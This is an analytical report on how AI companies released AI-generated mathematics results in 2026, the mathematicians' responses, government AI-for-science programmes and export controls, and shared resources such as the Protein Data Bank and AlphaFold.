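That summer OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the public prices of another OpenAI model. On 28 August OpenAI began training a new internal model, and in early September it announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the new model had also resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians.

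### What the Fields medallists objected to

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration, which one of them, Terence Tao (2026), posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that famous problems had served as landmarks because solving one used to require new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. A company that treats problems as a benchmark wants only the solution, and it can collect many solutions without anyone understanding more. The medallists also complained that companies rushed to announce results, leaving no time to write them up properly or cite the earlier work behind them.

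In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that standards of understanding have always changed. He pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and expected groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. But people wrote that proof and each could explain a part, while an AI proof may start with nobody who can explain any of it. Nguyen's argument therefore holds only if enough people want to interpret proofs they did not find, and the field has usually kept its highest rewards for finding them.

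In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, the computational biologist Lior Pachter (2026) agreed with the medallists about the companies but doubted their account of mathematics. He wrote that the field had not nurtured students and ideas with the care the declaration described. He also pointed out that the medallists criticised rushed announcements but admitted they had not had time to consult more widely before making their own.

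### An advisory group with no power to decide

OpenAI responded to the declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, AGMAI, and invited others to join. Its nine members are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The members include Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' declaration, and Timothy Gowers, who published his reasons for not signing it.

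Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, conceded that companies could ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity. He joined anyway because mathematicians who refused to advise a company on how to release results could hardly complain about how it released them. In a comment on the post, Jerome Buzzi replied that the companies could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had cared about those standards. Buzzi thought mathematicians would do better to organise themselves.

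The group asked for comments and received more than 600. It published its advice on 29 September in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality may be less than half, and people with strong views were probably the most likely to reply, so the survey is a rough guide to what mathematicians as a whole wanted.

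AGMAI began by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use, warning of a "two-tier system" in which companies advance faster than everyone else. The rest of its advice was for companies that continued anyway. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-assisted proof, AGMAI said, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should disclose how it got the result and pay for others to work it out.

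### What OpenAI released on 6 October

A week later OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, which fall into 372 families of results. The company wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice. The table compares that advice with what the company did. Its details come from OpenAI, Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) and the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Xena Project, which promotes formal proof, counted the Lean files.

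| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The prompts behind each result | No prompts among the materials its announcement lists, though nearly every paper came from a single prompt |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| Time taken and estimated cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose problems | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
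| Formal proofs as far as possible | Lean versions of about 45% of the papers |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own page on GitHub, with old versions kept public |
| Funding that existing nonprofit bodies distribute | A promise to fund workshops and conferences |

OpenAI therefore met several of the requests only in part. The 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems imply a success rate of around 9%, but without a list of the failures, readers can't tell whether the model solved a tenth of the hard problems or just the easiest tenth of a mixed set. The three-hour figure also covers only successes. If failed attempts took as long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for each family of results.

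OpenAI warned that papers without a formal proof might contain mistakes. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also promised better citations and clearer writing in future releases, which AGMAI had wanted companies to provide from the start. It said it was looking for a repository that the mathematical community would host.

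### The case for OpenAI and the case against

OpenAI continued testing closed models. It answered that testing them on mathematics and other sciences helps it build tools for those fields sooner, and that it was working to release this model responsibly.

There is a good argument for what OpenAI did. Anyone can read the papers and build on them, whereas Celera made scientists accept restrictive terms before they could see its gene sequences. If OpenAI had left the problems alone until it released the model, mathematicians would have waited longer for every one of these results. The company also published some of its failures and consulted some of its critics, though it did not have to.

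Other mathematicians lost the chance to get these results first. If three hours of Pro computing takes about three hours on one account, ten accounts running day and night could have attempted all 4,000 problems in 50 days. Many university departments could afford that, so the main barrier was permission to use the model. OpenAI could have tested the model on problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, instead of on open ones. But such problems are scarce, and a company has to try unsolved problems to find out whether its model can solve them.

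The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejected the release altogether. It objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work and that OpenAI had claimed legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring its main request. It called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The complaint about AGMAI's request is fair. The association's claim that the release does not advance mathematics is harder to accept, because other mathematicians can use the correct theorems in their own proofs. If mathematicians boycotted OpenAI, the people explaining those theorems would also be the ones the company picked.

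### Paying for explanation

On 15 October the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and science, announced a joint effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research. The three partners committed $15 million in money and resources, including $5 million from OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

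Robert Lipshitz's experience gives a rough idea of whether that is enough. The mathematician used a $20-a-month Claude subscription to return to questions in knot theory that he had set aside. He then spent 50 to 100 hours checking and rewriting the proofs for one paper, as Seskir (2026) recounts in *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science*. At that rate, checking and rewriting the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals would take 36,000 to 72,000 hours, or 20 to 40 years of full-time work. If employing a mathematician costs $200,000 a year, the work would cost $4 million to $8 million.

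The fund could therefore cover one release of this size. Formal proofs would save some checking, but Lipshitz had guided the research, and someone new to the problem might need much longer. Finding specialists who want to spend months on other people's results may be harder than paying them. The work would also continue for as long as companies kept releasing hundreds of papers at a time.

According to Seskir, AGMAI warned in October that companies that choose who interprets their results could steer researchers towards company priorities. On 26 October OpenAI announced further results, some in theoretical physics, and invited outside working groups to study them. The groups helped decide how the results would be released and are free to reach their own conclusions. OpenAI acknowledged that by choosing the groups' first leaders, it had influenced who took part first and who got early access.

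The review of the physics result shows that a group can be independent in its conclusions. The result concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof but said that the company had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*).

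### Anthropic and the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic released its best-known result differently. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

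Anthropic's result was a single theorem with a named mathematician behind it, whereas OpenAI had issued hundreds of papers, mostly from single prompts. The whole proof was formal, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library certified it the next day after several independent checks (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*), so nobody had to take Anthropic's word that the theorem was true.

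Mathematicians can know that a proof is correct without understanding it. At one line a second without a break, reading the first version's 17 million lines would take 197 days. A version of 76,000 lines, which would take 21 hours to read at that rate, appeared five days after the release. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians can study the shorter version, though even a short formal proof may still give little idea of why the theorem holds.

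Anthropic kept at least as much control over the choice of problem and the date as OpenAI did. It avoided much of the dispute about evidence because it released a result that outsiders could check completely.

### New rules for conferences and hiring

Mathematicians and computer scientists cannot tell a company what to do with its model, but they decide what earns credit in their own fields. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has used this power in its rules for 2027. Its programme committee observed in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

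Submissions have roughly doubled despite the limit, from about 800 at each of the two previous meetings to 1,665 on the conference's public list for 2027 in November. There might have been even more without the limit. The video requirement is probably more useful, because a person who only typed a prompt will find it hard to explain the proof. But reviewers still have to spend time watching the videos, and a fluent presenter could learn a script.

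Hiring may matter more than any one conference, since a job lasts longer than a publication. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described a proposal from theory faculty for hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October also wanted universities to change what they reward. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends more credit for people who take part in large collaborations and more support for curated repositories of results.

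These rules can reduce the reward for unexplained proofs, but mostly for people who want academic careers. OpenAI can attract customers and investors with a theorem that no conference accepts. The rules pressure a company mainly through its academic partners and through employees who may want to return to a university.

### Which powers the companies kept

The companies kept almost complete control over who could use their strongest models. AGMAI could ask for prompts and costs but could not run the October model. Lipshitz's work shows that a cheap public model is enough for some research. But a public model does not help someone whose problem only the unreleased model can solve, and the owner may solve that problem before releasing the model.

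Companies also chose the problems for those models. Mathematicians had posed most of the famous questions, so a company that wanted publicity had a reason to work on questions the field already valued. Questions that aren't famous are at greater risk of neglect. Scientific American, in its coverage of the Leiden Declaration, described the worry that companies will favour problems that show off their models but have little effect on mathematics. For now, researchers can still use public models to pursue other questions, so OpenAI and Anthropic choose the problems for their own best systems but not for the whole field.

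Outside pressure had slightly more effect on timing. On 21 September OpenAI announced, without giving details, that it had solved more than 100 open problems. It published its manuscripts 15 days later. Until then, a doctoral student working on an open problem had little way of knowing whether the model had already solved it. AGMAI asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible, and OpenAI consulted it about how to release them, but OpenAI set the date. Competition may be a stronger constraint. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the same theorem, VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A company that withholds a result for a month now risks losing the credit, which encourages early release and the hurried write-ups that the medallists disliked.

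The companies gave up the most control over who explains the results. The Simons Foundation can support work that OpenAI does not direct, and anyone can study a public proof without an invitation. However, OpenAI picked the first leaders of its working groups. For publishers that run shared research platforms, Seskir suggests asking whether researchers could continue the project if their relationship with the provider ended. By that test, researchers could keep using the published proofs, since copies are easy to keep, but any work that needs the unreleased model would stop.

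This record covers about six months and mainly two companies, both trying to impress customers and investors with their models. It shows that an organised field can win better disclosure from companies within weeks. It is poor evidence of how a company would behave once it no longer needed the publicity.

### Biology and materials

Theorems can't be patented, so a company loses little by publishing one, and doing so advertises its model. A promising drug or battery material is worth money, and publishing it too early can forfeit a patent or give away a trade secret, so companies will probably release such discoveries later and with less detail. The exception is work meant to demonstrate a model. Anthropic was open about its protein-design campaign, including the failures, but it was not trying to sell those proteins.

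The choice of problems matters more when each attempt costs more. OpenAI could try 4,000 problems in mathematics because each took a few hours of computing. A company that has to pay for laboratory tests or a clinical trial can pursue far fewer, and it will tend to pick those that might make money. Attempts at theorems cost so little that a company could try many neglected ones, but someone would still have to fund a trial for a neglected disease.

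AGMAI's requests would need changes too. There is no formal proof that a drug works, so an independent laboratory would have to repeat the experiment. For that it would need the materials and exact methods as well as the paper. A list of failures would be more valuable than in mathematics. If ten laboratories each spent $50,000 on a compound that a company already knew to be useless, one published entry could have saved them $500,000. But publishing the list would also help the company's competitors, so the company is less likely to do it voluntarily.

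In medicine, however, outsiders have authority over the company. It needs hospitals and volunteers for its trials, and in most countries it cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has examined the evidence. OpenAI needed nobody's approval to announce its theorems. New materials usually need no general approval either, although some uses, such as aircraft parts, require certification. For most materials, a company could therefore keep the powers it has in mathematics, and it would have more reason to keep its discoveries secret.

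## Government programmes and national barriers since 2025

Since late 2025, several governments have begun using the laboratories and datasets they own to choose research questions in AI-assisted science and set terms for everyone who works on them. This gives them more control over research than a drug regulator has, because a regulator can only approve or refuse what a company brings to it. These governments have also tightened control over the chips, models and data that leave their territory.

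### How the Genesis Mission works

President Trump started the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The Department of Energy runs the programme through its 17 national laboratories. The order directed the department to connect federal supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. AI agents on the platform are supposed to test hypotheses and automate research. The Energy Secretary and the White House science adviser draw up a list of national challenges and update it every year. The order required the first list to include at least 20 challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors.

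The aim is to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade, which would take growth of about 7% a year. It is unclear how to measure this. The order calls for an annual report on advances, publications and prototypes, but AI makes publications much easier to produce. In fields that depend on slow experiments, the robotic laboratories may matter more than the models because of the validation bottleneck.

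*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the mission's first $320 million went largely to projects at the national laboratories. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and the Department of Energy had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). By October, the number of projects had risen to 297.

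Most Genesis Mission awards are small. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes first awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. After six months the department decides which teams may compete for three more years of funding, and it expects only a small fraction to win. Teams that already had results could apply directly for the larger awards. In October the department announced 12 of the larger awards, worth $159 million in total (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Among the recipients, the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a simulated copy of its fusion device, MIT leads a project on the basic particles of matter, and the University of California San Diego leads one that will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold.

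Technology companies supply many of the Genesis Mission's tools. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, together about 71% of the total. The contributions go to the Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members offer computing, AI services or expertise. In return, members gain access to shared data, computers and facilities under separate agreements, according to *The Genesis Mission*, a guide by the consultancy Everglade.

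The credits probably cost the companies less than $2.4 billion, because providing an hour of computing costs them less than its list price. The credits may also bring in future customers, because a team that builds its experiments around one company's model may have to pay full price or rebuild its methods when its credits run out. Every large team must include a company and a national laboratory, but the department only encourages universities to join. Wilkinson found that companies outnumbered every other kind of participant in the first 278 projects.

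### Who may take part and who owns the results

US universities, companies, nonprofits and national laboratories can lead a Genesis project, and individual researchers do not have to be citizens or permanent residents. In April the Department of Energy allowed foreign institutions to join as subcontractors, and advised applicants to show that no American partner could do the same work. But the model contract in the department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), posted on 2 July, bars foreign institutions unless the department grants a waiver. The work must also take place in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise. Researchers must disclose their foreign connections. The department can exclude a person or institution it considers a risk, and nobody can appeal the outcome of such a review.

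Under the contract, whoever makes an invention can keep the patent. The government gets a permanent free licence to use the invention, including to develop AI models for science. Products based on the invention must be made mostly in the United States, unless the owner shows this is not commercially feasible. An owner who breaks that rule can lose the patent to the government. The department can also make an owner license an invention to others if the owner is not developing it or a health need is unmet.

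Data and models can fall under either of two sets of terms:

| | Open terms | Proprietary terms |
|---|---|---|
| Government's rights | Unlimited use of everything the team delivers | Limited use of protected data until an agreed number of years has passed |
| Publication | Encouraged | The team may keep its curated data and models confidential for those years |
| Sharing with foreign-controlled organisations | No two-year restriction | Needs permission until two years after the project ends |
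| Sharing with organisations under the control of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Belarus | Export-control law applies | Needs permission, with no time limit |

Under the proprietary terms, neither restriction on foreign sharing applies if the team licenses its work free of charge to the general public. The contract therefore restricts selective sharing with allies more than open release. For example, a team that developed a model to predict the properties of new alloys would need the department's permission to give the unpublished model to one laboratory in Toronto. But it could put the model online under a free licence for everybody, including laboratories in Beijing, as long as it complied with export-control law.

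How much the public receives will depend on which terms the teams sign. A university may be happy with the open terms, but a company that hopes to sell its model has a reason to ask for the other ones. When a team works with a national laboratory and no proprietary data are involved, a standard side agreement commits both to releasing their data and models under an open-source licence. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) also lists a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the department launched in August.

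Genesis could therefore add a good deal to a scientific commons, but it is not one, because the department and the White House choose the topics, admit the users and can change the terms for the next round. Researchers can propose projects but cannot vote on the rules.

### The dispute over money and priorities

Some physicists believe their budgets are funding Genesis. According to Almeida (2026), on the blog of a company that serves grant applicants, nuclear physicists at national laboratories learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third. Congress had kept funding for the department's Office of Science roughly steady, but Almeida wrote that officials had moved money internally to Genesis. A company blog is weak evidence for the size of the cut, but the complaint has spread beyond it. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year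 In*, Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the head of Genesis, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds.

Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. Suppose a field receives $90 million a year in ordinary grants, loses $30 million of it to Genesis, and then wins $20 million back in Genesis awards. Its total funding has fallen by only 11%, but that $20 million can pay only for projects that use AI. A physicist whose experiment has no use for AI now competes for $60 million instead of $90 million. An official could fairly say that most of the money stayed in the field, even though this physicist has lost access to the full $30 million.

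The administration's wider budget makes the dispute harder to settle, because it proposes cutting the Office of Science by $1.261 billion for 2027, about eight times the value of the 12 large Genesis awards. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which represents research organisations, asked Congress to reject the cut and provide $9.5 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Tech Policy Press, in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, that Genesis should be one part of federal research and not a substitute for other agencies' work. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil also called for higher research spending, along with a bipartisan law to make Genesis last. Without such a law, a future president could quickly end the programme.

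The other main criticism is about which questions get studied. Jeannot argues that Genesis is a geopolitical decision more than a scientific one, with priorities and deadlines that come from national security and industrial competition. The order supports this reading, since it opens by describing "a race for global technology dominance". The awards support it less well, because they include research on the basic particles of matter, which has no obvious use in a race with China, and because scientists wrote the proposals themselves. Genesis seems to narrow the range of topics without determining each project.

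The short deadlines may narrow research more than the topics do. A team has six months to show that AI gives it a measurable advantage. This suits groups with a large dataset and a slow method to replace, but not those with an unusual idea that might take ten years to produce results, even though such work depends most on public money.

### Programmes in China, the European Union and Canada

China's State Council put science first among the six areas in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which calls for scientific AI models, better-equipped laboratories and shared datasets. The European Commission published *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* two months later. It proposed RAISE, a virtual institute that pools computing, data and talent, and set aside €600 million to give researchers and start-ups more computing power. The *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*,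 from December 2024, is mainly a plan to build and pay for computing. Of its C$2 billion, up to C$1 billion is for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for commercial data centres, and up to C$300 million for helping smaller companies buy computing time.

| Programme | Who pays | Who may use it | Who owns the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | Federal agencies, with tools and credits from companies | Vetted US institutions, and foreign ones by waiver | The institution that made it, with a free licence for the government |
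| China's AI Plus plan for science | National and local governments, and companies | Mainly Chinese institutions | Usually the institution that made it, with approval needed for transfers abroad |
| EU science strategy | The EU budget and member states | Researchers in the EU and in associated countries, and some start-ups | The institution that made it, with open access to papers |
| Canada's compute strategy | The federal government and private investors | Canadian researchers and companies | The university or company, under its own rules |

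All four usually leave ownership with whoever did the work, but they differ more in where the results can go. For state-funded projects, Chinese law requires an institution to get approval before transferring the rights abroad or giving a foreign organisation an exclusive licence, which resembles the proprietary Genesis terms. The EU is more open to partners, because researchers in associated countries such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom can join many of its projects, though it can also restrict sensitive ones.

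Canada's plan lets the people who use the computers choose which questions to study. But control over computing alone gives Canada only limited independence. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, a Canadian laboratory with its own data centre could have kept running an open-weight model, but not Fable 5. Canada also still has to buy its advanced chips from abroad.

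### Controls on chips and computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for several years, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

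The rule may also affect scientists who have nothing to do with China. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that Raschka placed 93 days behind the best closed ones. If each new release starts three months behind, a university that relies on Moonshot's models would be at most nine months behind with a release every six months, but up to 15 months behind with one release a year. Other developers may fill the gap, but many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

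China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

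This comparison covers only two buildings, and a country can spread its chips over many sites. Thousands of separate protein simulations do not need to run in one place, but training a frontier model is harder to divide. Chinese companies are also turning to domestic chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that Huawei's newest chips already handle a substantial share of live requests to one of DeepSeek's models. This is an early sign of independence but does not prove it, because answering requests is easier than training a model.

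Colossus 2 also belongs to a private company. Gil told Tech Policy Press that the US government itself has a gap in AI supercomputing capacity. American companies therefore hold most of the US lead in computing, which helps explain why Genesis relies on their credits.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing a restricted model on computers abroad, but not using it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

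Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and developers who want to export new open-source technology would get simpler licensing. The exemption protects the models scientists have already downloaded, but the licensing could give officials influence over future releases, because the government can refuse or delay even a simple licence. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

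The draft also affects what a foreign laboratory can keep private. The developer never sees the laboratory's data if the model runs on the laboratory's own computers, but if the laboratory can only send questions to a server in China, the Chinese company could in principle learn which experiments it is planning. Many laboratories would rather use a weaker model than accept that risk, and many Chinese laboratories presumably feel the same about American servers.

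### Limits on genomic data

The United States and China also restrict foreign access to human genetic data, which biological AI needs for training. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China and five other countries from its controlled-access databases. A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month generally prohibits deals that would give those countries genomic data on more than 100 Americans, with exemptions for some research. China requires a security review before anyone exports genome sequences from more than 500 people.

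These limits protect privacy and may make misuse harder, but they could make medical AI less accurate. Suppose a harmful gene variant occurs in one in 1,000 people in China and one in 100,000 in the United States. A database of 500,000 Chinese patients would contain about 500 carriers, and an American one of the same size about five. An AI scientist with only the American data would probably miss the link between the variant and disease.

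Researchers can sometimes exchange findings without moving the records. A Chinese hospital could run an American team's program on its own computers and send back only the totals. But both governments would have to trust that the program did not copy individual genomes and that the totals were genuine.

### Concentration at home and fragmentation abroad

The pattern mixes concentration and fragmentation. In the United States, a few companies own the strongest models and most of the advanced computing, and one department now controls access to a national platform. The companies compete with each other, so no single body has control. China's government has more authority over its companies, but China also has several rival developers. Between the two countries, fragmentation is greatest in chips, genomic data and unpublished results from government projects.

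Papers and open-weight models still move fairly freely between the United States and China. A mathematician in Shanghai can read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, and a biologist in Boston can download a Chinese model. Both governments' new rules also exempt open release, perhaps because neither government can withdraw what is already public. The current division is therefore much milder than the one after 1914, when journals arrived more than a year late.

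People can still move between countries, but less easily than files. Genesis accepts foreign researchers who work at American institutions, but the June order on Anthropic's models applied to foreign nationals inside American companies. Earlier political tension discouraged some Chinese students without any formal ban, and a laboratory takes longer to replace a missing generation of students than a missing dataset.

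If either government removed the exemptions for open release, scientists abroad would lose access to new models as well as chips, and the two research systems could separate quickly.

### Proposals for treaties and joint laboratories

In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their main science agreement, signed in 1979, for five years. It avoids most of these problems because it is now limited to basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies. A broader treaty could allow scientists to analyse each other's genomic data under supervision or guarantee that open-source releases stay exempt from export controls. Either would help without requiring the governments to share frontier models.

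A joint laboratory would do more to provide computing power, which papers and open-weight models cannot replace. The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a "CERN for AI", a large publicly funded laboratory for Europe and like-minded countries. If a training run needs 40,000 chips and eight countries can each afford 5,000, none of them could do it alone. Together they could do one run at a time, but they would have to agree on whose project goes first.

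Membership would determine whether such a laboratory reduced fragmentation or only shifted the divide between countries. In June, Axios reported a $1 billion information-sharing partnership between the Genesis programme and Japan, a US ally, but under the July contract a Japanese university would still need a waiver to join a funded Genesis team. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025, with a possible headquarters in Shanghai. If the United States and its allies build one institution and China and its partners build another, smaller countries will have access to more computing power but may have to choose which side's rules to accept.

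## Shared scientific infrastructure in operation

Governments planning a joint AI laboratory can learn from the archives, software and machines that scientists already share. Some of these have run for decades, and AI companies now depend on several of them.

### The Protein Data Bank and its deposit rule

The Protein Data Bank records the positions of the atoms in proteins and other biological molecules. American public funders, including the National Science Foundation (NSF), pay for one centre, and European and Japanese funders support partners that publish the same archive. Anyone can download every entry and use it for any purpose, including profit.

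In the 1980s many crystallographers published protein structures in journals but withheld the atomic coordinates, which gave them a head start on later work. After colleagues campaigned against this, the International Union of Crystallography told authors in 1989 to deposit their coordinates in the Protein Data Bank, though it let them delay release for a year. By the late 1990s leading journals wanted the data public on the day of publication. The archive cannot punish anyone, but journals enforce the rule by refusing papers without an entry number, which an editor can check in a minute. Scientists comply because they need the paper for credit.

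The rule doesn't apply to people who don't want to publish. Drug companies work out many structures showing how a candidate drug binds to its target, and they keep most of these structures private. They can use the whole archive without adding to it.

Relying on journals also makes fraud slow to correct. Software and expert curators check each new entry and publish a report on its quality, but the archive generally withdraws an entry only if the author asks or a journal retracts the paper. In 2009 the University of Alabama at Birmingham concluded that a former researcher had probably fabricated about a dozen structures. The US Office of Research Integrity did not issue its own finding until 2018.

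### AlphaFold and its open reproductions

DeepMind could train AlphaFold because the Protein Data Bank existed, and the CASP contest gave it a goal. Channing and Ghosh argue that the contest contributed most by stating the problem clearly and scoring every entry the same way, which drew a whole research community to the problem. The organisers test entries on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released, so no entrant can train on the answers.

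In 2021, DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 and launched a database of its predictions with the government-funded European Bioinformatics Institute. Anyone may use the predictions, even commercially, if they give credit. DeepMind could stop improving the database but could not take back copies people have already downloaded.

The company shared less of AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code, although the journal normally expects authors to share it. Scientists could use the model only through a website that limited daily predictions, offered a short list of small molecules and banned commercial use. Meanwhile, DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to design drugs. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. In November 2024, DeepMind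 released the code and let academics apply for the trained parameters, both for non-commercial use only.

By then others had built their own versions. The Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery released theirs that summer and autumn, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed with Boltz-1, which companies could use freely. They could do this quickly because the paper described the method and most of the training data were in the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind's restrictions gave it a lead of about six months before researchers had a usable alternative.

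A model trained on private data would be much harder to copy. Several drug companies, including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, have worked together to train a version of OpenFold3, another open reproduction, on their own structures without sharing those structures with one another. The model builds on public data and open code, but only the participating companies get the improved version.

Estimates of AlphaFold's effect on research are still rough. Innovation Growth Lab reported in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 deposited over 40% more new experimental structures than other structural biologists, and that these structures were less like known ones. Users may already have differed from non-users in ways that explain part of the gap, and Google DeepMind, which publicised the figure, benefits from a large estimate. Still, the result suggests that good predictions can support experiments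 rather than replace them, for example by helping a laboratory interpret its measurements.

### Public data and private products

Critics argue that AI companies turn public data into private products. The Protein Data Bank's managers estimate that an experimental structure costs about $100,000 on average, so replacing the 230,000 structures that Channing and Ghosh count would cost about $23 billion. Taxpayers paid for most of the original structures, and a company then decided who could use AlphaFold 3. Chesterman and Loy (2026) add in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities struggle to examine, reproduce or contest the closed models their own research relies on.

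The reply is that companies leave the public data intact and contribute a good deal in return. DeepMind's free database holds about 870 predictions for every experimental structure in the archive. Another DeepMind system, GNoME, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, and Channing and Ghosh report that outside researchers have already made 736 of them. Public laboratories might have taken years longer to produce either set of predictions.

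This is a strong defence of AlphaFold 2 but a weaker one of AlphaFold 3. The deposit rule applies to crystallographers who contribute structures, but not to companies that train models on them. The archive could require these companies to share their models, but it would rarely be able to detect violations, and restrictive terms might deter harmless users, as Celera's did. Journals are in a better position to require sharing. *Nature* could have refused to publish DeepMind's paper without the code, as it would have refused a crystallographer's paper without an archive entry number.

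The critics' case is also strong in scholarly publishing. *Governing the scholarly AI commons* (Moore, 2025) describes publishers that license academic books and articles for AI training, as Taylor & Francis has done with Microsoft. The terms of such deals are opaque, and Moore suspects some could include data on what researchers read or wrote in peer reviews. Academics do most of the writing and reviewing without payment from the publisher and have little say in who buys the result.

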